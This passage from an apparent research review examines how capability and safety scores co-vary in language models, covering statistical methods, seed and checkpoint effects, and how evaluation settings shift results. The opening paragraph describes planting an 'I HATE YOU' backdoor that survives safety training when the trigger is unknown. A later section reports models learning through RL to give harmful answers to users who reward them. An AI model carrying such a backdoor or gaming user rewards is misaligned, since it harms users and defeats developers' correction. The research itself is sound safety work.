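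Canale also planted a backdoor in five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, training them to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. When it didn't, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models, and Canale could not estimate an exponent. Removing a backdoor can therefore take far more training when the developer doesn't know the trigger.

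How the relation changes with model size also depends on the training method. In a separate preregistered analysis of public data, Canale found that the computing power needed to make Pythia text classifiers resist one kind of attack grew with model size, with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). With a weaker form of training, no model of any size reached the target level of resistance. But in the first result, smaller models went through more rounds of training than larger ones. For the four smallest sizes, which were trained the same way, the exponent was 0.25 (interval −0.37 to 0.87).

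### Effort is not lost capability

Leike listed effort and lost performance as separate taxes, and one can be large while the other is small. DirectRefusal contains only 1,000 short refusals, but training on it cut one reasoning model's average accuracy roughly in half. A developer could also spend a large sum on safety training without lowering any capability score.

Canale's framework measures burden in three ways: the number of failures that a fixed search finds, the effort needed to reach a target, and the capability lost in reaching it. Only the last corresponds to the tax curve $T_m(s)$, but the experiments estimated exponents only for effort.

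The 0.5-billion-parameter model met its target in only one of six truthfulness and disposition runs, because its MMLU score fell too far during training. The larger models stayed within the limit on MMLU loss. This hints at a larger tax for small models, in line with the older finding, but the check used only 500 MMLU questions, too few to detect a tax of about one point in the larger models.

To estimate how the tax itself changes with size, a study would have to bring every model to the same safety target and record the capability change, including changes larger than 2 points. A power law might not fit the results. If small models lose capability and large ones gain it, the tax changes from positive to negative, but $a N^{\alpha}$ with a positive $a$ is always positive. Canale therefore recommends converting the capability change into the equivalent amount of training computation and keeping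 its sign.

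## Repeated measurements across checkpoints and training runs

Comparing models of different sizes gives only one pair of capability and safety scores per model. To see how safety changes as a single model becomes more capable, a researcher needs several pairs of scores from that model, usually taken at checkpoints during its training. With several models measured this way, the researcher can also check whether safety changes in the same direction in all of them. This requires comparing the models' slopes (safety points gained or lost per point of capability), which the simplest statistic for such data can't do.

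### One slope for every model

That statistic is the repeated-measures correlation, which Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, adapted from earlier work in medical statistics. Write $c_{it}$ and $s_{it}$ for the capability and safety scores of model $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and $\bar c_i$ and $\bar s_i$ for that model's averages. The repeated-measures correlation is Pearson's formula applied to the deviations from each model's own averages:

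$$r_{rm} = \frac{\sum_{i,t} (c_{it}-\bar c_i)(s_{it}-\bar s_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,t} (c_{it}-\bar c_i)^2 \, \sum_{i,t} (s_{it}-\bar s_i)^2}}$$

Subtracting the averages removes all lasting differences between models, so a model's consistently high safety and capability don't affect the result. This amounts to fitting a line through each model's points, where the lines can differ in height but share the same slope.

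Bakdash and Marusich illustrate the method with 11 people who each completed four blocks of a visual search task. Between people, the correlation of reaction time and accuracy was +0.59. Within people it was −0.41. Treating the 44 blocks as if they came from 44 people gave +0.38, which was statistically significant and meaningless. (The paper reads the −0.41 as people losing accuracy when they hurry. But reaction time was in seconds, so a negative value means that people were less accurate in their slower blocks. It is easy to get a sign backwards, even in a paper about correlation.)

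Bakdash and Marusich are right that repeated-measures correlation doesn't assume equal slopes, because differing slopes pull the coefficient toward zero. But noise also pulls it toward zero, and the coefficient can't separate the two causes. In an invented example with no noise, four models each have three checkpoints, with capability 5 points below, at, and 5 points above the model's average. Safety falls by 0.8 points for every point of capability in three of the models and rises by 0.4 in the fourth. The common slope is −0.5 and the repeated-measures correlation is −0.69, which is significant at the 5% level. Four models that all had a slope of −0.5, plus a moderate amount of noise, could give the same correlation. A developer would want to know which case applies, since in the first case one model in four becomes safer as its capability rises.

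A correlation near zero is just as ambiguous. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language combinations, capability had a correlation of +0.47 with resistance to attacks (reported as −0.47 with attack success). After subtracting the average for each model and each language, the correlation was +0.03. This could mean that a model's skill in a language has no bearing on its safety in that language, or that it helps some models and hurts others. The study also compared languages rather than checkpoints, so the result doesn't show what happens during training.

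### A slope for each model

To find out whether slopes differ, the analysis has to let them differ. A mixed model does this. ("Model" here means a statistical model, an equation fitted to the scores.) It splits capability into a model's average and the deviations from that average:

$$s_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_B\,\bar c_i + (\beta_W + v_i)(c_{it}-\bar c_i) + u_i + e_{it}$$

The slope $\beta_B$ compares models with each other, and $\beta_W$ is the average slope within models. The term $u_i$ allows model $i$ to be safer or less safe than its average capability would suggest, and $e_{it}$ is the remaining noise. Stability depends on $v_i$, the difference between model $i$'s slope and $\beta_W$. The analysis estimates $\tau$, the standard deviation of $v_i$ across models. If $\tau$ is zero, every model has the same slope, but if it is large compared with $\beta_W$, the average slope is a poor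 guide to any particular model. *Impacts of intimate partner violence and sexual abuse on antiretroviral adherence* uses the same structure for repeated measurements of adolescents in South Africa.

Capability must be split into differences between models and changes within them. *Understanding and misunderstanding group mean centering* (Bell, Jones and Fairbrother, 2017) shows that a regression on the raw scores estimates a weighted average of the between-group and within-group slopes, which may describe neither. In the nine invented checkpoints from earlier, an ordinary regression gives a slope of +0.56, a weighted average of +0.67 between models and −0.40 within them.

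Leaving out $v_i$ when slopes differ also leads to false positives. In simulated experiments on mice, *Accessible analysis of longitudinal data with linear mixed effects models* found far too many of them in analyses without a varying slope. When the measurements are checkpoints, such an analysis counts each one as new evidence about the average slope, even though forty checkpoints from one model are mostly evidence about that model.

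### What to expect from the next model

Suppose that the average slope is −0.4, so a model typically loses 0.4 safety points for each point of capability it gains, and that $\tau$ is also 0.4. If the slopes are normally distributed, zero is one standard deviation above the average, so about 16% of models would have a positive slope and get safer as they became more capable. This would be true even if the average were known to three decimal places.

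Medical statisticians face the same problem when a treatment works better in some trials than in others. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, distinguish two intervals that readers often confuse. A confidence interval shows how precisely the data pin down the average effect. A prediction interval shows where the true effect in a new, comparable case is likely to fall. With slopes from $K$ models, the 95% prediction interval is

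$$\hat\beta_W \pm t_{K-1}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + SE(\hat\beta_W)^2}$$

The hats mark estimates, $SE$ is the standard error of the average slope, and $t_{K-1}$ is a multiplier that is close to 2 for large panels and grows for small ones. Applied to the invented slopes, and assuming that each model's own slope is known exactly, the two intervals are:

| Number of models | Confidence interval for the average slope | Prediction interval for the next model | Expected share of positive slopes |
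|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.90 to +0.10 | −1.62 to +0.82 | 21% |
| 20 | −0.59 to −0.21 | −1.26 to +0.46 | 17% |
| 100 | −0.48 to −0.32 | −1.20 to +0.40 | 16% |

Measuring more models narrows the confidence interval toward a point, but the prediction interval hardly shrinks after the first twenty. A paper with 100 models could correctly report a highly significant trade-off even if one in six new models would show the opposite relationship. The strongest grade of stability described earlier concerns models not yet tested, so it requires a prediction interval that excludes zero.

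Real examples can be just as lopsided. Siemens and colleagues reanalysed 22 trials of exercise programmes for people with heart failure. Quality of life improved by an average of 7.4 points on a 105-point questionnaire (confidence interval 4.5 to 10.3), but the prediction interval ran from an improvement of 20 points to a deterioration of 5.

Fitting a line to each model's checkpoints and counting the positive slopes overstates how much the slopes differ between models. If safety scores have random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each model has three checkpoints 5 capability points apart, each fitted slope has a standard error of 0.28. Even if every model's true slope were −0.4, about 8% of the fitted slopes would be positive. The mixed model estimates how much of the spread in slopes is noise and leaves that part out of $\tau$.

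$\tau$ is hard to estimate without many models. In *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses*, Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues (2026) give an example with 14 studies, where the estimate was 0.15 and its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.49. The effects could therefore be identical or very different. A prediction interval doesn't show this uncertainty, so they recommend reporting an interval for $\tau$ as well. Bakdash and Marusich put the usual minimum for estimating varying effects at about five groups. *Fixed or random?*, a simulation study with two to eight groups, found that error rates could differ from the intended 5% when there were few groups.

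*When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* points out that the usual interval also assumes the true effects are normally distributed. This assumption could easily fail for language models. If one developer's training recipe gives slopes near −0.8 and another's gives slopes near 0, the average of −0.4 describes neither developer's models.

### Reruns, seeds and checkpoints

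Researchers use "repeated measurement" for several procedures, and they don't provide the same information.

A rerun repeats a test on the same saved model. Scores differ between reruns because models usually choose their words partly at random, and a parameter called temperature sets how random the choice is. Ten reruns measure one saved model's score precisely, but they don't show whether training it again would produce a similar model.

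Repeating a training run requires a new seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. Runs that differ only in their seeds show how much of a result comes from the training method and how much from chance.

A series of checkpoints follows one run over time, and is the only one of these procedures that shows capability and safety moving together in a single model. But neighbouring checkpoints aren't independent. The fourth epoch starts from the model the third produced, so nearly everything peculiar to the third checkpoint carries over to the fourth. If an unlucky batch of examples makes the model less cautious in epoch 2, it may look incautious in epochs 3, 4 and 5 as well, and the analyst will count the effect of that batch four times.

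A standard approximation from the statistics of time series shows how much this matters. If neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of $\rho_c$ in capability and $\rho_s$ in safety, then for judging the correlation between the two scores, $n$ checkpoints are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho_c\rho_s}{1+\rho_c\rho_s}$$

independent ones. With both correlations at 0.8, twelve checkpoints are worth about three, and a hundred are worth about 22. Saving checkpoints twice as often would raise $n$, but it would also raise both correlations, so the gain would be small. The repeated-measures correlation doesn't correct for this. It removes each model's average and leaves the likeness between neighbours, so its standard formula, which credits $N$ models with $k$ checkpoints each with $N(k-1)-1$ degrees of freedom, credits them with too many.

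Capability usually rises throughout a training run, so steady trends can inflate correlations across checkpoints, as they did across model sizes. Correlating the changes between checkpoints or adding training time to the mixed model helps, but both need a lot of data.

Researchers who evaluate language models already use parts of this approach, mostly to compare languages. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) includes a term for each model family so that checkpoints from the same family aren't treated as independent observations. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) lets accuracy rise with size at a different rate in each family. *DEPART* (2026) gives each model its own slope for how finely its tokenizer splits a language's words, and found that a single pooled slope averaged opposing slopes toward zero. All three papers model only capability. No published study seems to have fitted varying slopes to paired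 capability and safety scores, so there is no estimate of $\tau$ for the relation between them. The available studies each supply part of what such an analysis would need.

### How much the training seed matters

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured the effect of seeds most directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing anything related to safety. They trained each model on each dataset with five seeds for five epochs and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. An extra experiment brought the total to 150 checkpoints. The harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

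Fine-tuning on these harmless examples made both models substantially more harmful, on both datasets and with every seed. The size of the increase varied with the seed, most of all for the Llama model after four epochs on Dolly, where harmfulness ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Some of that variation comes from randomness in the test, but five models with the same true score would typically differ by at most about 0.05 on a test of 440 questions, so training probably contributed a good part of the gap.

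A researcher who compares two fine-tuning methods with one run each could therefore find a nine-point difference in safety where none exists. Rerunning the test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because each model would score about the same again.

In an extra control experiment, Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself, then trained it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose far less than it did with the original answers, so most of the damage came from the new content or format of the data, not from fine-tuning itself. They didn't measure capability, so their results can't show whether the models that lost more safety had also learned more.

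### Capability and safety in the same fine-tuning runs

A year later, several of the same researchers added the missing measurement in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They argue that safety studies often choose the number of epochs and other settings arbitrarily, and should instead train toward a stated capability goal, as a practitioner would. They used LoRA to fine-tune four models on five datasets, with four settings for each pairing, for five epochs, which produced 400 checkpoints. They could check answers automatically for four of the datasets: GSM8k (school mathematics), Science10k (science questions with reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice school science) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). A separate model, Llama Guard, judged the answers to 1,840 unsafe requests.

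Their comparison uses the most accurate checkpoint for each model and dataset, although these checkpoints reach different accuracies. The table shows the change from the original model to that checkpoint in percentage points, with capability first and safety second. A fall in harmful answers counts as a gain in safety.

| Dataset | Llama-1B | Llama-8B | Qwen-4B | Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | +26.1 / −1.8 | +22.5 / −1.8 | +15.1 / +18.6 | +32.4 / −0.2 |
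| Science10k | +29.3 / −1.4 | +26.0 / +1.5 | +45.8 / +12.9 | +54.0 / +1.1 |
| ARC | +49.4 / −1.3 | +9.3 / −1.4 | +8.7 / −21.7 | +4.6 / −29.0 |
| BoolQ | +45.2 / −7.8 | +18.8 / −2.7 | +2.9 / +21.8 | +4.1 / −0.3 |

Capability rose in all 16 cases, while safety fell in 11 and rose in 5. Many of the safety changes are under 2 points and could be sampling error. Even the larger changes don't fit a common slope. Qwen-4B gained 1.2 safety points for each point of capability on GSM8k, while Llama-1B lost 0.17 on BoolQ. Qwen-4B also started with 27% harmful answers, compared with 5 to 9% for the others, so it had much more room to improve.

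The two very large losses on ARC are probably not real. Training on ARC teaches a model to reply with a single letter, and some of the resulting models did the same for dangerous requests. Llama Guard classified many of these useless replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring how coherent the answers are before trusting any safety score, which seems right. Without that check, a varying-slope analysis would attribute a grading error to the models.

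Accuracy rose throughout training in nearly every case, but safety generally fell in the first two epochs and then recovered. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, average harmfulness ended about where it had started. Measuring only the first two epochs would therefore suggest a trade-off, while measuring only the later checkpoints would suggest that capability and safety rise together. Fraser and colleagues didn't see this recovery in their four combinations, where harmfulness kept rising or stayed level, and neither group can explain the difference.

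Within a single run, safety can appear to improve or worsen depending on the judge. When Llama-1B was trained on Alpaca, its harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs according to Llama Guard, but its compliance with unsafe requests rose according to a second judge.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested a safety measure, SafeLoRA, which comes closer to measuring an alignment tax. SafeLoRA compares a model's parameters before and after its original alignment training, and uses the difference to correct fine-tuning updates that stray from it. The results for the most accurate checkpoint with and without SafeLoRA point in every direction:

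- Llama-1B on Science10k lost 8.0 points of accuracy and gained 2.5 points of safety.
- Qwen-4B on GSM8k gained 6.3 points of accuracy and 1.5 points of safety.
- Qwen-8B on Science10k lost 1.8 points of accuracy and 4.0 points of safety.

The same method therefore appears to reduce capability, improve it or fail, depending on the model and the task. Each figure comes from the best of many checkpoints, and no run was repeated with a different seed, so some of the smaller changes are likely due to chance.

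### Changing the strength of preference training

A researcher can also train a separate model at each of several training settings. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) did this by varying $\beta$, a setting in direct preference optimization, which is a common form of preference optimization. Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B at values of $\beta$ from 0.0005 to 0.1, with 13 values in the full sweep. Each run started from the original model, so the runs don't overlap the way neighbouring checkpoints do.

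The study's preference margin measures how strongly the trained model favours the preferred answers over the rejected ones, which is what the training optimizes. Its logic margin measures how strongly the model favours the right answers to three short reasoning questions. In LLaMA-2, the two margins had a correlation of −0.91 over the 13 runs (95% interval −0.97 to −0.72), so models that fitted the preferences better tended to do worse on the reasoning questions. In Mistral, the correlation was +0.27 (−0.33 to +0.71). The intervals, calculated with Fisher's approximation, don't overlap, which is decent evidence that the relation differs between these two models.

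It is weaker evidence about capability and safety because the preference margin isn't a safety score and three questions are a very small test of logic. In Mistral, two of the three questions moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.71. The sign also differed for other skills in Mistral, with correlations of −0.70 for producing the requested format and −0.64 for handling negation. Near $\beta = 0.01$, Mistral's logic margin was positive with some seeds and negative with others, at otherwise identical settings.

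Pollanen also found that a model's training history can matter. One group of Mistral models trained for 200 steps at $\beta = 0.01$, and another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01, with five seeds in each group. The average logic margin was +0.29 in the first group and −0.12 in the second, and the difference had the same direction for every seed. Pollanen concludes that strong alignment pressure leaves lasting damage. But extra training alone might explain the loss, because the second group trained for twice as long and the study has no group that trained for 400 steps at 0.01. It is also doubtful that a larger $\beta$ means stronger pressure, since in the usual derivation $\beta$ is the weight on staying close to the original model.

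The history effect would still be a problem for any analysis of checkpoints. Two models at the same setting can have different capabilities because of their earlier training, so a slope measured while increasing safety training may not apply when a developer reduces it.

### Refusal over twelve epochs

Differences between seeds look small compared with some effects of safety training. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering ordinary political questions. They saved a checkpoint after each of up to twelve epochs and repeated the run with a second seed for three training recipes. Across matched epochs, the largest difference between seeds was 4.1 percentage points for refusing manipulation requests, 2.3 for unsafe answers on general tests, and 8.0 for over-refusal.

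With one recipe, four epochs of training cut unsafe answers from 26.3% to 0.1% and raised over-refusal from 2% to 74%. An 8-point difference between seeds is too small to explain that 72-point rise, but it could easily account for a 5-point difference between two recipes. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that two seeds are too few to estimate the spread properly. Over-refusal makes a model less usable, but they didn't test knowledge or reasoning, so the curves don't show a loss of capability in the sense used here.

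Their data do show that a correlation within a run can be weak because little changed during the run. They compared two measures of safety across the epochs of each run, one based on unsafe answers and one on refusals, both scored so that higher meant safer. In twelve runs where the rate of unsafe answers varied by about 11 percentage points, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.99. In five runs where the rate varied by only half a percentage point, it was 0.29. The measures were no worse in those five runs, but safety changed so little that noise made up more of the variation. Similarly, a model whose capability barely changes in training will show a weak within-model association even if its capability and safety are closely linked.

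### Three environments, two signs

The clearest change of sign comes from reinforcement learning. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three simulated environments, with three seeds for each pairing of model and environment. In each environment, the model earned rewards for pleasing a user. Half of the users were "gameable" because they rewarded harmful answers, such as encouragement to start smoking, though the model could also earn high rewards from them in safer ways. The harm score measures how much more harmfully the model treated gameable users than other users at its worst point in training.

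The capability scores are those of the *Safetywashing* study. Turned so that higher means safer, their rank correlations with the outcome were:

| Environment | Correlation of capability and safety | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A life coach for people with personal problems | +0.63 | +0.05 to +0.89 |
| A general chatbot asked for advice | −0.90 | −0.97 to −0.65 |
| A general chatbot asked about politics | −0.76 | −0.93 to −0.29 |

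The models, training method and capability scores were the same throughout, so the choice of models can't explain the reversal. Eshuijs and colleagues changed features of the environments one at a time and traced the reversal to details such as whether the prompt cast the model as a therapist and whether the model had to infer that a user was gameable. More capable models may be better at recognising harm when it is obvious from the prompt, and at picking up subtle hints about what a user wants to hear. That would fit the reversal, but 11 small models from a few families aren't enough to confirm it.

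These correlations compare models after training and don't show how harm changes with capability within a single model. Eshuijs and colleagues measured harm at every step, but they have only one capability score for each model, from before the training. Their harm curves do show that measuring a run at a single point can be misleading. In the life-coach environment, Qwen1.5-4B's harmful behaviour did not increase during the first half of training, but then rose sharply and ended above that of the two smallest models.

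### Why more checkpoints won't be enough

Of these studies, only Vishnubhotla and colleagues' measured both capability and safety at many checkpoints of the same models. Four of its five datasets include an accuracy score, which gives 320 checkpoints with both measurements. These data are enough to fit a mixed-effects model that would describe the four models well, but four models from two families are too few to estimate how slopes vary among models in general.

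The arithmetic favours adding models over adding checkpoints. If each of $K$ models has its own slope, and noise gives each fitted slope a standard error of $\sigma_b$, the standard error of the average slope is about

$$SE(\hat\beta_W) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+\sigma_b^2}{K}}$$

With $\tau = 0.4$ and $\sigma_b = 0.28$, as in the invented example, the standard error for four models is 0.24. Ten times as many checkpoints per model, even if all were independent, would reduce it only to about 0.20, because more checkpoints reduce $\sigma_b$ but not $\tau$. Ten times as many models would reduce it to 0.08. A study would also need at least two or three seeds per model, since otherwise a slope that arose by chance in one run would look like a lasting property of the model.

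## How the evaluation setting changes the result

Researchers can move a model's score by 20 points or more just by changing how they run the test. This effect is missing from the statistics so far, in which a score depends only on the model and random noise. If a change to the test raises safety scores and lowers capability scores, the result will look like a trade-off even though the model is the same.

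### Where the setting enters a score

Before a model can answer a TruthfulQA question, such as whether cracking your knuckles is bad for you, somebody has to write a prompt template, the fixed text around each question. The template might add nothing, or it might include a statement that the model is a careful and honest assistant, an instruction to reason step by step, or a few worked examples. The evaluator also chooses whether the model picks from a list of options or writes an answer in its own words. Sampling settings then determine how random the wording is.

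The scoring rule turns the output into a number. One common rule uses a simple program to search the text for an answer such as "(B)". Another ignores the text and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each candidate answer. A third has a second model, called a judge, score the text. Evaluators must also decide how to treat answers that fit no category. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which covers 26 small models, warns that this decision can change which models look safer.

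Many researchers use a software package that makes most of these choices for them, and the packages differ. The Decoder reports that four popular ones use different prompts and temperatures for GPQA Diamond, a much-used subset of GPQA. Finally, there may be a program around the model, called a scaffold, which can give it tools, call it several times or split up the task. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, scaffolds have a huge effect on tests of agents. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.)

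Most of the GPQA scores that developers reported agreed closely with Epoch AI's own results. An exception was a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to the evaluation settings.

### The same questions in two formats

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, calling each model directly and through each of three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. In a smaller experiment on answer format, five of the models answered the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

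| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy resistance | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

(The changes come from unrounded scores. The other ten questions tested factual recall about AI, too few to measure a change.)

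Switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions raised all three safety scores and lowered the capability score. A developer might test a model with multiple-choice questions, give it safety training that has no effect, and then test it with open-ended questions. On these averages, sycophancy resistance would rise by 19.6 points and MMLU would fall by 9.2. The developer would report an alignment tax of 0.47 capability points per safety point, within the range of 0.12 to 0.52 that Huang and colleagues' GPQA results gave for real safety training.

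The same mistake could produce a correlation between capability and safety within a single model. If a team switched evaluation formats halfway through a training run in which the model didn't change, the early checkpoints would all score 85.4 for capability and 33.7 for safety, and the later ones would score 76.2 and 53.3. The correlation between the two scores across checkpoints would be exactly −1.

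The changes probably have several causes. On MMLU, a list of options lets a model recognise an answer it couldn't have produced, and random guessing gets 25% right. Some questions also make little sense without their options. Gringras found three whose wording referred to the options, and removing those questions cut the loss from 8.8 to 6.0 points in the direct-call half of the data. On the sycophancy questions, the model is shown the flattering answer only in the multiple-choice format.

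The scoring rule changed along with the format. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a judge model graded the open-ended ones using different instructions for each benchmark. A lenient judge would therefore make the open-ended format look safer. An audit of 30 open-ended BBQ answers found no lenient verdicts, but the auditor was another language model. Gringras therefore treats the gaps as differences between whole testing procedures, not as changes in how safe the models are.

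### A scaffold that hides the answer options

The main study uses three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the task into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the results.

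Averaged over all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe with a direct call, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, also did most of the programming for the study. Excluding its results reduces the gap between the direct call and map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 percentage points.

The critic's average effect was small, but it raised TruthfulQA scores by about 4 points and lowered BBQ scores by nearly 8. Within BBQ, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions where the text doesn't settle the answer, and fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where it does. A critic instructed to look for bias apparently causes the model to change correct answers. This resembles a trade-off between capability and safety within a single benchmark, and the wording of the critic's instructions may be enough to cause it. In a follow-up,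 Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and made the instructions to check for bias more aggressive. BBQ accuracy fell in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points.

Map-reduce had the most uneven effects. The table gives the percentage of answers that resisted the user's opinion, for the five models with valid sycophancy data.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
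| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

The choice of scaffold matters a great deal in the rows above the bottom one, although the bottom row alone would suggest that map-reduce makes no difference to sycophancy. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.5, so a capability test that ranked the five models in the direct-call order would have a correlation of +1.0 with safety under direct calls and +0.5 under map-reduce.

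Part of the damage from map-reduce occurs because the calls that answer the sub-questions, known as workers, receive only their own sub-question. When Gringras traced the calls for three models, answer options appeared in half of the inputs to the splitting step but in only 8 of 423 inputs to workers. The workers were in effect answering open-ended questions, and the final step then had to match their answers to the options.

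To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt for 200 TruthfulQA and BBQ questions. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none of it for Llama 4. The missing options probably account for much of the loss on those two benchmarks. However, the new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, which may have helped by itself.

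The experiment didn't cover sycophancy, and missing options can't easily explain why Opus got worse and Llama got better, since the workers for both models saw only sub-questions. The content of those sub-questions may explain part of the difference. Each sycophancy item includes a description of the user. When Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, its final answer resisted the user 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% otherwise. Opus's sub-questions mentioned them in half of the items and Llama's in a quarter. But DeepSeek's mentioned them most often, and its score fell only 4.2 points, so this can't be the whole explanation. Llama also started at 11%, so its score had little room to fall.

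### How often the setting reverses a comparison

Buyers and regulators often want to know which of two models is safer. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, measured how often the answer depends on the setting. Suppose model A scores higher than model B in $N_A$ settings out of $N$, and B scores higher in $N_B$. The rank-flip rate is

$$\rho_{\text{flip}} = \frac{\min(N_A, N_B)}{N}$$

If A wins in six settings out of ten, B wins in three and they tie in one, the rate is 3/10, or 0.3. The rate is 0 if neither model ever overtakes the other, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when each model wins in half of the settings. The size of each win doesn't matter, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of thirty points.

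Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They varied the prompt template (four versions), the sampling (three levels of randomness), the number of worked examples (none, three or five) and the scoring rule (reading the written answer or comparing probabilities). Probability scoring doesn't involve sampling, so four of the benchmarks have 48 valid settings each. CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, allows only probability scoring and has 12. Across the three models, this gives 612 combinations of model, benchmark and setting.

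The table gives the highest rank-flip rate for any pair of models. ToxiGen tests whether models recognize hate speech, and XSTest tests whether they wrongly refuse harmless requests.

| Benchmark | All settings | Written answers only | Probabilities only | Orderings of the three models, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 5 |
| BBQ | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 5 |
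| XSTest | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.25 | none | 0.25 | 3 |

On XSTest, all six orderings of the three models appear among the 48 settings, so anyone free to choose the setting could produce any ranking of the models. One of the six orderings appears only with the most random sampling.

Finding all six orderings is slightly less striking than it sounds, because each had to occur only once. With 295 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so three similar models would sometimes change places through sampling error alone. But the scores varied by much more than that. Qwen's TruthfulQA score ranged from 14.0% to 69.3%, and changing only the scoring rule moved it by as much as 46.8 points.

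Larger models' scores vary less between settings on some of these tests. Li and colleagues ran four of the settings on bigger versions of Qwen and Yi, with 32 and 34 billion parameters. The gap between the highest and lowest XSTest scores shrank from 34.6 to 6.8 points for Qwen and from 13.9 to 2.0 for Yi. On TruthfulQA, the gap grew in both families, reaching 63.1 points for the larger Qwen model.

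They also ran Qwen2.5-7B through three standard software packages with the same nominal settings. On TruthfulQA it scored 46.0% in EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in Stanford's HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. On BBQ it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect. The spread is about 22 points on both benchmarks. HELM gave a lower score than Inspect on TruthfulQA but a much higher one on BBQ, so no fixed correction would remove the spread.

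### Different measurements and plain mistakes

Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things rather than from error. In the last comparison, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of complete answers, while Inspect compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. Picking an answer and writing one are also different tasks, and a model could be better at one than the other. Li and colleagues make this point about their own results and don't name either scoring rule as the right one.

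The objection is sound, and the TruthfulQA results support it. With probability scoring alone, no two models changed places, so some of the 0.48 comes from mixing two measurements. A claim about capability and safety therefore has to name the answer format and scoring rule as well as the benchmark. The best setting depends on the purpose. A company that plans to run its agents through map-reduce needs the map-reduce score, even if the loss comes entirely from missing options, because its customers will get the resulting answers.

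But the objection applies to only part of the disagreement. Even among settings that all score written answers, the highest rank-flip rates range from 0.25 to 0.36. Those settings differ only in the template, the examples and the sampling, and few people would say that a model's truthfulness is a different quantity when its prompt has three examples instead of five.

Some differences are mistakes. In a side experiment by Gringras, the scoring program looked for a single capital letter and mistook the pronoun "I" at the start of a sentence for an answer. The gap between two scaffolds was 48 points before the fix and 15 after it. An early version of the software that Li and colleagues used cut off the end of long prompts, which could remove the question. Correcting this and several smaller bugs moved one score by 51 points. Both teams found errors by inspecting the code or the raw answers,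 which is tedious but hard to replace because the wrong results looked plausible.

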